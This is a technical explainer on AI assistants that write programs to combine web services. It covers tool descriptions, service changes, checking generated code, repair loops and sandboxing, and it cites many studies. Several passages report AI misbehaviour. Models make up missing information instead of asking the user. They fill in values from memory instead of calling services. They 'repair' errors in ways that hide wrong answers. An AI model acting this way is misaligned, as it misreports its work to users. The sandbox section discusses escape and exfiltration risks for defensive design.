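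Cloudflare's design has a more serious limit for an assistant that combines services, because the program runs on the company's server and can reach only its API. If the three services in the Dallas request all worked this way, the model would have to write a separate program for each and pass the results between them through its context window. Carey acknowledges that the design solves the problem for a single API, and says Cloudflare is working on a version that covers several servers.

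Companies can also shrink a catalogue by offering fewer, larger tools. Anthropic recommends offering one tool that creates an issue from a conversation, rather than four that separately fetch the conversation, parse the messages, create the issue and attach a link. That advice matters less in code mode, because a program can chain the four small tools, and small tools are easier to recombine for unforeseen requests. For services with hundreds of operations, Anthropic itself recommends Cloudflare's design.

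### Letting a small model choose the tools

Rai expected a further gain from a router, a small model that reads the request first and decides which tools the main model sees. The results didn't confirm this, the study's central hypothesis. Over 238 tasks, the router raised success in code mode from 0.878 to 0.945 for Gemma and from 0.529 to 0.676 for Nemotron, but lowered it from 0.996 to 0.983 for Qwen. None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference on the score that combined success, tokens and time. The test was smaller than Rai had calculated it needed to be, so a router may still help weaker models. Qwen had almost no room to improve, and the router made it about 1.4 seconds slower per task.

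The router had more trouble with large catalogues. Before it ran, a separate search step drew up a shortlist of tools whose descriptions resembled the task. The shortlist contained every tool needed for only 65 per cent of tasks when the catalogue had 200 tools, and for 44 per cent when it had 2,000. The Dallas request, for example, doesn't mention height or basketball statistics, so a search for similar wording could easily miss the tool that looks up a player's height. A model that does its own searching can work out that it needs a height and then look for a tool that provides it.

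The assistant therefore needed a fallback for missing tools. Rai's first version switched to direct tool calling and let the model request more tools without limit. Each request added long descriptions for the model to reread on every later run, and some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. With 2,000 tools, the average task took 223 seconds and four of the ten succeeded. Rai then changed the fallback so that the model first tried code mode with a search of the full catalogue, and after that could request more tools only twice. The average fell to 16 seconds and nine tasks succeeded. Code mode without a router also completed nine, in about 6 seconds.

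### Descriptions that are wrong or incomplete

Search and stubs both depend on text that somebody at the service wrote, and much of it is poor. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. They found at least one defect in 97.1 per cent of the descriptions. The standard was demanding, since a description failed if it was weak on any one of several points. But 56 per cent failed to explain clearly what the tool does, and 89.8 per cent didn't state its limitations. PayPal's description of its invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Descriptions on companies' official servers were no better on average than those on volunteers' servers.

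Unstated limitations in a service can mislead a program. One tool that the team tried fetches past share prices from Yahoo Finance, but returns nothing if the start and end dates are the same. A person who asked for one day's price would probably notice that something was wrong, but a generated program might record that the share didn't trade that day and go on to the next calculation.

Writing longer descriptions has mixed results. The team had a language model rewrite the descriptions of a standard set of tools, then tested four models with them using direct tool calling. Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the models took 67 per cent more steps and did worse than before in about one case in six. Leaving the examples out of the new descriptions didn't significantly reduce success, so shorter descriptions can work about as well. The tests don't show whether code mode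 would benefit equally, though Rai's results suggest that describing return values would help code mode more than direct tool calling.

A false description can do more damage than a missing one, since nothing prompts the model to check it. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers and had a language model compare the descriptions with the code behind them. It flagged 3,449 cases in which the description gave the wrong meaning for an input, and 773 that failed to mention a side effect (a change the tool makes in the world). It also found no description of the return value in 3,093 cases, a much smaller share than in the survey by Shi and colleagues, who counted only formal schemas, not mentions in the text. These counts are rough because they come from GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model.

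Wang's team also found 7,894 cases of repeated tool names. Two connected services may each offer a tool called `get_data`, and a model that browses by name can't distinguish them. When several servers offered the same function, models chose the one with the best description 72 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. This gives honest providers a reason to write good descriptions, but an attacker can also use a description to mislead the model.

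### Services that change

A correct description of a service may become wrong within months. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, checked remote MCP servers on a public hosting platform every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. Many servers on such a platform are probably hobby projects, so an airline's API should last longer. The team also compared the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, 32.5 per cent of the original tools had changed and 22.1 per cent had been withdrawn.

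To test the effect on assistants, Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers in the ways they had observed. GPT-5.4 did 13.7 per cent worse on the altered servers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 14.4 per cent worse. The models were given the new descriptions, so these results don't measure the effect of out-of-date stubs, which might well be larger. They suggest that a thoroughly tested assistant can get worse when a service adds or changes tools, even if every description is accurate.

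Because the assistant writes a new program for each request, nobody has to repair an old one when a service renames a field, as they would with ordinary software. This advantage disappears if the assistant works from stored stubs, or if it follows Anthropic's suggestion and saves working programs for reuse.

A renamed field usually causes an error, but some changes leave a call valid and alter what it does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents one such change in the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. If a program creates a repository without specifying who may see it, version 1.3 of the server makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. A program written for version 1.4 could publish confidential code if its call reached a server running version 1.3, for instance after the operator reversed an update. A call that explicitly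 asked for a private repository worked correctly on both versions.

Software can catch the GitHub change by comparing the two versions' descriptions, but such comparisons don't catch every change. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a server for databases, let a certain call change data even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same call, though the schema hadn't changed.

Some of the upkeep can be automated. *DeltaMCP* (2026) presents a system that compares two versions of an API's specification and uses a language model to rewrite only the tools affected by the changes. This helps when a company updates its API and specification but forgets to update the MCP server, though it can't help if the specification itself is wrong.

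### A checklist for a service's description

These points apply both to a company that publishes a service and to a developer who has to improve somebody else's description:

- **Result:** Give the name and type of every field, and say whether the result is a list or a single record. Put this in outputSchema, so that software can copy it into the stub.
- **Empty results and errors:** Make "nothing matched" look different from "the request failed", and describe both.
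- **Units and formats:** State the unit, currency, time zone or date format of each value, in the inputs and in the result.
- **Limits:** Give the maximum number of results and any date ranges that don't work. Include a field that shows when a result is incomplete.
- **Side effects:** Say what the tool changes, who will see the change and whether a second call repeats it.
- **Defaults:** Say what happens if the caller leaves out an optional input. If the default affects privacy, money or deletion, make the input compulsory.
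- **Purpose and name:** Explain when to use this tool instead of a similar one, and choose a name that no other connected service is likely to use.
- **Length:** Remove whatever doesn't help a caller, starting with examples that repeat the schema.
- **Versions:** Publish a version number and keep the old form working while users move to the new one, as *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends. Raise the number when behaviour changes, even if the schema stays the same.
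- **Testing:** Before each release, call every tool in a test account and compare the results and side effects with the description. Include calls that leave out the optional inputs and calls that the service should refuse.

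## Writing the program and finding the errors in it

A fuller program for the Dallas request can use seat pitch, the usual measure of legroom on aircraft. Seat pitch is the distance from a point on one seat to the same point on the seat in front. Three invented services with good stubs supply the data: a player directory, a flight search and a seat guide.

```python
player = players.lookup(name="Shaquille O'Neal")
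needed = 0.45 * player["height_cm"]

found, page = [], 1
while page is not None:
    reply = flights.search(origin="SFO", destination="DFW",
                           date="2026-10-20", page=page)
    found.extend(reply["flights"])
    page = reply["next_page"]

options = []
for flight in found:
    seat = seats.roomiest(aircraft=flight["aircraft"],
                          layout=flight["layout"])
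    pitch = seat["pitch"] * 2.54
    fee = flight["seat_fee"]
    if fee is not None and pitch >= needed:
        options.append((flight["fare"] + fee, flight["id"], round(pitch)))

options.sort()
print(options[:3])
```

The first line fetches the player's record. The second multiplies his height of 216 centimetres by 0.45, the same rule of thumb as before, and gets a minimum pitch of 97.2 centimetres.

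The flight search returns its results in pages of a few flights each. Every reply includes the number of the next page or, on the last page, `None`, which is Python's value for "nothing here". The program starts with an empty list and page 1. Its `while` loop requests a page, adds the flights to the list and repeats with the next page number until it gets `None`.

The `for` loop goes through the flights. `seats.roomiest` looks up the economy seat with the most pitch on that aircraft. Airlines often fit out the same type of aircraft in more than one way, so the program also passes the layout from the flight's record. The seat guide gives pitch in inches, so the program multiplies it by 2.54 to get centimetres. `seat_fee` is what the airline charges for that seat on top of the fare, or `None` if no such seat is left. The `if` line keeps the flight only if the seat is on sale and has enough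 pitch. The next line records the total price, the flight and the pitch.

`sort` then puts the cheapest option first, and the last line prints up to three options for the model to read. Suppose the services hold these five flights:

| Flight | Page | Aircraft | Fare | Seat fee | Pitch of roomiest seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K101 | 1 | A321, layout 1 | $210 | $60 | 39 in (99 cm) |
| K205 | 1 | A321, layout 2 | $150 | $45 | 35 in (89 cm) |
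| K318 | 1 | B739, layout 1 | $130 | None (sold out) | 40 in (102 cm) |
| K422 | 2 | B739, layout 1 | $140 | $70 | 40 in (102 cm) |
| K530 | 2 | A321, layout 1 | $260 | $60 | 39 in (99 cm) |

The program prints the right answer:

```
[(210, 'K422', 102), (270, 'K101', 99), (320, 'K530', 99)]
```

K205 costs less than any of these but is too cramped, and K318 has no suitable seat left.

### Five faults and their output

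Many flight searches have an option for direct flights, so the model might add `nonstop=True` to the call. This search has no such option, and the program stops before it has fetched a single flight:

```
TypeError: search() got an unexpected keyword argument 'nonstop'
```

The user is lucky that the stub rejects the invented parameter. Some stubs pass on whatever they receive, and many web services ignore inputs they don't recognise, so the program could have carried on and offered flights with a change in Denver.

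If the model takes the pitch for centimetres and leaves out `* 2.54`, every seat seems too cramped, as in the shorter Dallas program, and the list is empty:

```
[]
```

The model might also write a single search call instead of the `while` loop. The program then sees only the first page:

```
[(270, 'K101', 99)]
```

This seat exists, fits the passenger and has the right price, but the user pays $60 more than necessary because K422 was on the second page.

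The next fault is to leave out `layout`. Suppose the seat guide then assumes layout 1, the most common one. K205 has layout 2, so the program joins the flight to the wrong seat map:

```
[(195, 'K205', 99), (210, 'K422', 102), (270, 'K101', 99)]
```

The assistant recommends K205, and the passenger finds on board that he has ten centimetres less than it promised.

Finally, a model may guard against missing values by writing `fee = flight["seat_fee"] or 0`, which turns `None` into zero. The sold-out flight then gets a seat fee of nothing:

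```
[(130, 'K318', 102), (210, 'K422', 102), (270, 'K101', 99)]
```

The faulty record ranked first in the last two cases because a program that looks for the lowest price favours any mistake that makes a flight look cheaper or roomier than it is. One such mistake among 40 flights is enough to spoil the recommendation.

Only the invented parameter stopped the program. The other four faults are silent errors, and only the empty list looks at all suspicious.

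### Which checks catch which faults

| Fault | Effect | A check that catches it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented parameter | Error message | Type check before the run | A stub that lists the permitted inputs |
| Inches read as centimetres | Empty list | Assertion about the range of the pitch | A rough idea of normal values |
| First page only | Best offer missing | Assertion about the number of flights | A reply that includes the total |
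| Wrong aircraft layout | Cramped seat recommended | Schema validation | A schema that makes `layout` compulsory |
| Missing fee counted as zero | Sold-out seat recommended | Test on sample data | A sold-out flight in the sample |

The quickest check is for syntax. Python's parser can check within milliseconds, and without calling any service, whether a text is legal Python, but all five faulty programs pass this check.

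A type checker also works before the program runs. It compares every function call with the declared inputs, so it would reject `nonstop`. It would also reject code that misspells a field when reading a reply, but only if the stub declares the fields, and most real servers supply no schema for their results. Like Viv's planner, it can detect the mistake with inches only if inches and centimetres have different types.

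Type checkers miss many errors even with well-documented code. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested two common checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on programs that six language models wrote using public Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Between 8.1 and 40 per cent of the models' answers used a function, input or other feature that didn't exist. These rates are out of date, since the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the limits of the checkers probably still apply. The team examined 600 failures by hand and judged that a checker of this kind could catch at most 48.5 to 77 per cent of them, depending on the set of tasks. Many of the others depended on the data, such as a column that mixed numbers and text.

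False alarms are also common. On one set of 1,000 data-science problems, half of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged ran to completion. An assistant that rewrites every flagged program will waste time on code that worked, and may break it. A narrower check that only compares calls with the documentation may do better. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes such a tool for code being moved from one API to another, and reports that it raised fewer false alarms than language models acting as judges.

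Schema validation compares the inputs of each call and the fields of each reply with the service's schema while the program runs. It would stop the program if the seat guide began to send the text "39 in" instead of the number 39. But JSON Schema, the format that MCP uses, allows undeclared fields unless the schema forbids them, so an invented parameter may pass. The four silent errors would also pass, because every value in them is valid, but if the schema required `layout`, validation would stop the program that left it out.

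An assertion is a line that stops the program if a condition is false. Two of them would catch two of the silent errors:

```python
assert 60 <= pitch <= 250
assert len(found) == reply["total"]
```

The first assertion fails when the pitch is 39. It works even if the model has written the program to treat the guide's figures as centimetres, because the model can also estimate how far apart aircraft seats are. The second fails when the program has read only one page of results, provided that the flight search returns the total number of matches. Assertions catch only the errors their writer anticipated. A developer can write a few useful ones for each service and put them in the code behind the stub, so that they run whenever a generated program calls the service and the model doesn't have to include them.

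To test a program on sample data, the software replaces the services with prepared replies and compares the program's output with the known answer. The five flights above would expose all four silent errors because they include a second page, two layouts of one aircraft and a sold-out seat; without these cases, every faulty program would pass the test.

A request made only once has no known answer to check the program's output against, but a developer can still test relations that should hold whatever the user asked for. For example, if the software adds a roomy seat for one dollar to the sample, that seat should appear first in the output. If the software then marks the seat as sold out, it should disappear from the output.

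The check that takes the most work is to have a second program written for the same request and compare the outputs. The model that writes it, preferably a different one, doesn't see the first program. If the outputs differ, at least one program may be wrong, or the models may have made different but reasonable choices. The second model may have decided, for instance, that 40 per cent of a passenger's height is enough, so it helps to settle such rules beforehand. If the outputs agree, both programs may still contain the same mistake. For example, if the stub doesn't explain what a missing seat fee means, both models may treat it as zero. The comparison suits only programs that look things up, because running two programs that each book a seat would result in two bookings.

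### The repair loop

When a program stops with an error, the software around the model can send the error message to the model, which then rewrites the program. The software runs the new version and repeats the process until the program finishes or the number of runs reaches a limit, such as the three per task that Rai allowed. This works well for `nonstop`, because the error message identifies the word to delete.

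Not every repair improves the program. Suppose the first version had simply added the seat fee to the fare without considering sold-out seats. It would stop at K318:

```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'NoneType'
```

The quickest way to get rid of this message is to write `or 0` after the fee. The program then finishes without an error message but recommends the sold-out seat. To fix the error properly, the model has to reread the service's description and find out why a fee might be missing.

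The tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues give an idea of how often this happens. They gave a language model, o3-mini, each program that had stopped, along with the error, and asked it to fix the problem. These are the results for programs by GPT-4:

| Set of tasks | Ran to the end, before and after repair | Correct, before and after | Ran but wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 76.8% → 85.3% | 47.7% → 49.3% | 29.1% → 36.0% |
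| ODEX | 57.0% → 67.5% | 35.2% → 43.2% | 21.8% → 24.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 79.6% → 82.6% | 46.0% → 47.2% | 33.6% → 35.4% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. On DS-1000, the data-science problems, repair got 85 more programs per thousand to run, but only 16 more to give the right answer. On ODEX, about three quarters of the newly running programs were correct. The share of silent errors rose in all three sets. A current model would probably make better repairs than o3-mini did, but the loop would still accept any repair that removes the error message, even if the program's answer is wrong.

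Sometimes the model shouldn't repair the program at all. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, describe a task in which the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist. The email service returns an error, and the right response is to ask the user for the correct address. The team found that assistants sometimes recognised that a task had a problem but made up the missing information instead of asking. The loop therefore needs a way out, so that the model can put a question to the user instead of writing another version. (An error message may also contain text from the service, which gives an attacker an opening.)

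The loop can't start on a silent error, because there is no message to send back, and `(195, 'K205', 99)` looks like a right answer. Assertions turn a silent error into a message that the loop can handle. The program can also help by printing a short account of its work, such as "5 flights on 2 pages, 1 sold out, 1 too cramped". This adds about 20 tokens to the model's input, and an account that mentions only one page can prompt the model to check for more.

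### Faults in tests of real models

The line-break fault that Patel and colleagues found in three OpenAI models was of the harmless kind that stops a program. A line break is one invisible character, which programmers can write inside quoted text as a backslash followed by an n. Although explicitly instructed to use real line breaks, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the backslash and the n instead, so any script of more than one line was invalid Python.

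Patel's team considers this a gap in the models' ability that later generations closed. The dates don't fit that explanation well, since GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which had no such trouble. The fault was also inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini scored 80.8 per cent on the chained calls, which the team says needed scripts of several lines, and it made every call in the first fan-out test. On another set of 31 entries, it scored 45.2 per cent with only the relevant function descriptions and 80.6 per cent with 128 descriptions. A developer who tries a model on a few requests could easily miss such an intermittent fault.

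The team's software ran each script once, with no chance to repair it, so a single misplaced backslash made the whole entry fail. An assistant with a repair loop would probably lose only a few seconds to the same error.

More worryingly, models filled in values from memory. When Patel's team asked which three of several countries had the largest populations, models often named them without calling the function for each country. The scoring software accepted these answers because they were right. A model doing the same in the Dallas program would write `needed = 0.45 * 216`. That is harmless for a famous retired player, but a model could also fill in the height of a player who has just joined the league, or a fare from its training data.

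A log of the program's calls can sometimes show that no service supplied a value. In the circle-and-square task, though, the example script called the circumference function and also used its own formula, so the log would look complete. Changing the sample data is a better test. If Shaq's height in the directory is changed to 180 centimetres, K205 becomes roomy enough and should appear in the output. If the output stays the same, the program isn't using the directory.

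### Invented package names

Models also invent the names of packages, the bundles of code that programmers download from public registries. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the package names in their answers didn't exist at the time. An earlier study of 2024 models, which used the same questions, found an average of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. The best of the five newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better than the best 2024 model. The one open model among the five, DeepSeek V3.2, now had a rate similar to those of the commercial models.

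An invented package name normally stops the program, because there is nothing to install. But if somebody has registered a package under that name, the installation succeeds and the program runs a stranger's code. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several companies with one package. Churilov found that people had registered about 1 per cent of the invented names within six months, at least one of them with malicious software. The other registrations may have been innocent, since researchers also reserve such names to protect users.

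An assistant that checks only whether a package exists can still install a bad one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a user's own computer, and half of the suspicious package names it flagged belonged to existing packages of poor quality that resembled well-known projects. Limiting the assistant to a short list of permitted packages is safer, and combining services rarely requires more than a few.

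These rates shouldn't be applied to tool names, because Churilov's models answered from memory, whereas a model in code mode has the stubs in its context and less reason to guess. Someone would have to measure separately how often models invent tools or inputs when the stubs are available. Rai suggests checking scripts against typed stubs before running them, but leaves this for future work.

### How often whole tasks succeed

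*AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of programs that combine everyday services. It contains working imitations of nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, filled with the data of about 100 imaginary people. Its 750 tasks include transferring money and compiling listening statistics. According to *ProST* (2025), an average task needs 1.8 apps, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code.

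In AppWorld, the assistant writes a piece of Python, reads the output or error and then writes the next piece, so the benchmark tests a series of short programs that the assistant can correct as it goes. Afterwards, software compares the apps' databases with their original state. The assistant passes only if it made every change the task required and no others. For example, it fails if it pays the right friend but also deletes a message. This check catches silent errors much better than a test of the final answer alone.

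In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed about 49 per cent of the normal tasks and 30 per cent of a harder "challenge" set, which involves apps that the training tasks don't use and longer sequences of calls. By 2026 scores were far higher. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 85.3 per cent of the challenge tasks on which they based their own test. These tasks have been public since 2024, which may have helped newer models, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

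AppWorld's original instructions contain everything the assistant needs to know. Chen and colleagues changed some of the tasks so that the assistant had to consult the user, either because the instruction was ambiguous or because the goal was impossible or needed the user's approval. A language model played the user and answered from a fixed list of facts. In this version GPT-5.5 completed 41.8 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 48.6 per cent. When GPT-5.5 received the user's answers at the start, it completed 78.1 per cent. So most of its failures came from not getting or not using information that only the user had, rather than from an inability to program the apps.

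Chen's team also ran the tasks with direct tool calling, and most models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 48.6 to 27.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 from 41.8 to 24.2, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did about equally well both ways. This is stronger evidence for using code than most of the earlier comparisons because the tasks are long, span several apps and change data, and software checks the outcome. But it better supports writing code in short steps, where the model can read each result, than writing one long program in advance.

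*Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) describes unmet preconditions as a dominant cause of failure in AppWorld. For example, a program may try to make a payment before logging in, or use a friend's name where the app requires an identification number. Such mistakes often produce an error message that the repair loop can use.

### Differences between runs

A model can write a different program each time it receives the same request. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. The services can also return different data, because fares and available seats change by the hour.

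Two assistants with the same average score can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose one always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, and the other has an 80 per cent chance of completing each task. Both average 80 per cent. If a task counts only when the assistant completes it three times in a row, the first still scores 80 per cent, but the second scores about 51 per cent. CAR-bench, a contest for AI agents, ranks entrants by a measure of this kind, with three independent trials per task.

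Good figures on how much results vary between runs are hard to find for programs that combine services. Patel's team and Rai both set the temperature to zero, and Rai ran each task only once per design, so their tests can't show much about this variation. Google gives results for repeated runs in Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0*, which tests models on building phone apps. Some tasks failed in all five runs, but one succeeded in three and another in two. So repeated runs can differ on the same task, but building apps is too different from combining services for these rates to apply.

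A developer can measure variation by sending the same request ten times against saved replies from the services and comparing the answers rather than the code, since two programs can look quite different and both be right. If eight runs recommend K422 and two recommend K205, one group probably contains a silent error, and the developer can compare the programs to find it. Most runs may misread an unclear stub in the same way, so the larger group isn't always right.

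### How errors add up

A program with ten steps has ten places to go wrong. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

```
0.98^10 = 0.817, or about 82%
```

An assistant can be very reliable at single calls and still fail many tasks. A ten-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable, but only about 60 per cent of the time if each step is 95 per cent reliable. GPT-5.5 completed 85.3 per cent of tasks on AppWorld, failing about one in seven. If a task consists of 9.8 calls and nothing else can fail, that score requires each call to be right about 98.4 per cent of the time.

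The assumption of independence often fails, but this does less harm than one might expect. If ten steps are each right 98 per cent of the time, the whole program is right between 80 per cent of the time (if no two errors ever occur in the same run) and 98 per cent (if all the errors always occur together). Independent errors would give about 82 per cent, which is close to the worst case, so errors with a common cause mostly raise the chance that the whole program is right. For example, a model that wrongly treats all lengths as centimetres may make three mistakes but spoil only one program.

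The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that errors cluster, at least across similar tasks. They made three variants of each scenario, for example by changing the items to buy. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.8 per cent of the tasks with an impossible goal. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed all three variants in about 24 per cent of scenarios, but it did so in 44 per cent. Some scenarios contain a difficulty, absent from others, that makes the model fail nearly every time.

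Checks and repairs can also raise the success rate. If half of the errors stop the program and the model repairs all of those correctly, the effective rate per step rises from 98 to 99 per cent, and the rate for ten steps rises from 82 to 90 per cent. Some errors do no harm. A program that reads only the first page of results still gives the right answer if the three cheapest suitable flights are on that page.

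One step in a program can make many calls. With 40 flights, the Dallas program calls the seat guide 40 times, but the model writes that line only once. If the model wrote 40 direct calls instead, each with a 99.5 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be only 82 per cent. In a program, the line is usually right for every flight or wrong for every flight, so a test on two or three flights has a good chance of exposing a mistake. A small test can easily miss faults that depend on a single record, such as the sold-out seat on K318, so the program should check every record as it goes through the loop.

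## Running the program in isolation with limited permissions

The Dallas program needs access to only three services. If the assistant's software ran the program as part of itself, the program would inherit all of that software's permissions, few of which are related to flights.

### What an unconfined program could reach

An assistant on someone's own computer can typically open that person's documents, photographs and saved logins. On a company's server, it can often read the API keys for every connected service, because developers commonly keep keys in environment variables, settings that any code in the same process can read. The server can usually also connect to other machines on the company's internal network, some of which may not require a password. If one process serves many users, its memory also contains parts of their conversations.

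This access can do harm without an attacker. Suppose the seat guide rejects a request and, to find the cause, the model writes a program that prints all the settings. The output, including the keys to the user's email and bank, enters the model's context window and probably the provider's logs, and the model may repeat part of it in its answer.

A sandbox has to restrict a program's access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a program that can read private files and reach the internet can send those files to anyone, and one that can change any file may be able to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

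### Five kinds of sandbox

Programs open files and send data by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how strongly they separate a generated program from a kernel that other programs also use.

The simplest kind of isolation on a personal computer is a restricted process, which runs like any other program except that the operating system blocks its access to certain files and connections. Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the working folder, and blocks the network by default. On Linux, Anthropic uses a tool called bubblewrap to restrict files and a relay to send network traffic to a proxy. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that allows or blocks each connection. The restricted process still uses the computer's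 own kernel, and it can read any private file that nobody has excluded.

Cloudflare's Workers platform uses isolates, which are separate instances of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, each with its own memory. One process can hold many isolates, so starting one doesn't require a new operating system or process. The isolates in Carey's design have no file system or environment variables. They share the engine, however, and Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Sharing a process also makes it harder to prevent side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from clues such as timing. Cloudflare therefore adds a second sandbox and installs V8 security fixes within hours.

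Programmers can compile code from many languages into WebAssembly, a compact format. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can affect nothing outside it except through functions that the surrounding software supplies. A developer can grant it only one folder and two settings, as *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did to test tools from MCP servers. The program still shares the runtime (the software that executes it) and the kernel underneath. Running Python this way also requires a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

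A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but containers on the same machine normally share its kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends stronger isolation for generated code, because a single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape. Blocking system calls reduces the risk but breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. Google's gVisor partly avoids this trade-off by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat application.

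A small virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and processor features help isolate that kernel from the host's. Amazon wrote Firecracker to run such machines for Lambda, its service for running customers' code. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million in QEMU, an older program for the same job, so it has fewer places for a flaw. It still relies on the host's Linux kernel for much of its work.

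People usually rank virtual machines as the strongest of the five because they share the least complicated code. But a virtual machine with an open network and a stored key may protect the user less than a well-configured container.

### How fast they start

These start-up times, in milliseconds, come from three sets of tests. Figures in different columns aren't directly comparable because each team used its own machine and measured something different.

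| Sandbox | *Nanvix* (2026) | *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) | Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025), in *WebAssembly and Unikernels* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no restrictions | 3 | – | – |
| WebAssembly | – | – | 6 to 188 |
| Container (Docker) | – | 572 | – |
| Container with gVisor | 161 | 680 | – |
| Virtual machine (Kata) | – | 1,913 | – |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | 1,055 | 2,400 | 94 to 96 |

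Firecracker's slowest reported start-up time is about 25 times its fastest. The *Nanvix* test booted Linux, set up a network connection and waited for a first reply, whereas Fiasco and colleagues packed each program with a minimal operating system instead of Linux. Agache and colleagues report less than 125 milliseconds with a stripped-down Linux kernel, and found that Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds. A builder who needs a reliable figure has to measure the set-up they will use.

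WebAssembly's start-up times vary widely because it compiles code as it loads. A trivial function took 5.6 milliseconds to start, but one that used a large image library took 188, nearly twice as long as Firecracker. Storing the compiled code avoids this delay. A generated program is new each time, so there is no compiled copy to reuse, but if it's in Python, the developer can store the compiled interpreter. On the same system, *Kirin* (2026) started about four times as many instances of a trivial service with WebAssembly as with Docker.

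Cloudflare claims that isolates start in a few milliseconds and use a few megabytes of memory. Containers can start faster than the table suggests. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the low-level component that creates a container took 44 milliseconds, so much of Docker's half second probably goes on other preparation.

Loading libraries can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 17.4 seconds to get a container ready with three large Python packages, including 15 seconds to download and unpack them. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with one package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An operator can't always prepare the right snapshot, because the model's code imported new packages after the first step in 31 per cent of the 6,833 sessions the team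 studied. Those sessions included a lot of data science, though, whereas the Dallas program doesn't import anything.

Each run of the model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so a user won't notice whether the sandbox starts in 5 milliseconds or 125. A user would notice a two-second start, but an operator can hide the delay by starting sandboxes in advance. If Firecracker takes 0.125 seconds to start a machine and users need eight new machines a second, the operator needs an average of 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare machine.

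Operators are also tempted to reuse a sandbox for several tasks when new ones start slowly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* advises a separate sandbox for each session, because a reused one can pass one user's data to the next user. Creating a new sandbox for every program is affordable. In March 2026, Cloudflare's price was $0.002 per generated program, plus processing charges, and the company waived the per-program fee during the test phase.

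For an assistant that only combines services, an isolate or a WebAssembly sandbox is probably enough if a second barrier separates the users. gVisor or a small virtual machine is a better choice for programs that need arbitrary libraries. Amazon's first version of Lambda also used barriers of different strengths. It used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another and virtual machines to separate customers.

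### How a confined program calls a service

The program has to reach third-party services, so a completely closed sandbox would be useless. Traditionally, the program gets network access and an API key for each service, but it can then send the keys elsewhere or use them for requests that nobody intended.

Varda and Pai describe a different arrangement, based on bindings. A binding is an object that the program receives and can use to call one particular service. General internet access stays off, and an attempt to use it produces an error. With a binding for the seat guide, one call from the Dallas program would go like this:

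1. The program calls `seats.roomiest(aircraft="A321", layout=1)`. The code behind this function has no key and can't open a network connection. It packs the function's name and the two inputs into a message.
2. The message goes to the supervisor, the part of the assistant's software that runs outside the sandbox. In Cloudflare's library, a component called ToolDispatcher handles this step.
3. The supervisor can now check whether this program may use this tool, and whether the inputs fit the schema.
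4. The supervisor takes the user's access token for the seat guide from its own storage, adds it to the request and sends the request to the guide's MCP server. (An access token is a key that a service issues for one user and a limited set of actions.)
5. The seat guide replies with a record that gives a pitch of 39. The supervisor passes the record into the sandbox and keeps the token.
6. The function returns the record, and the program multiplies 39 by 2.54.

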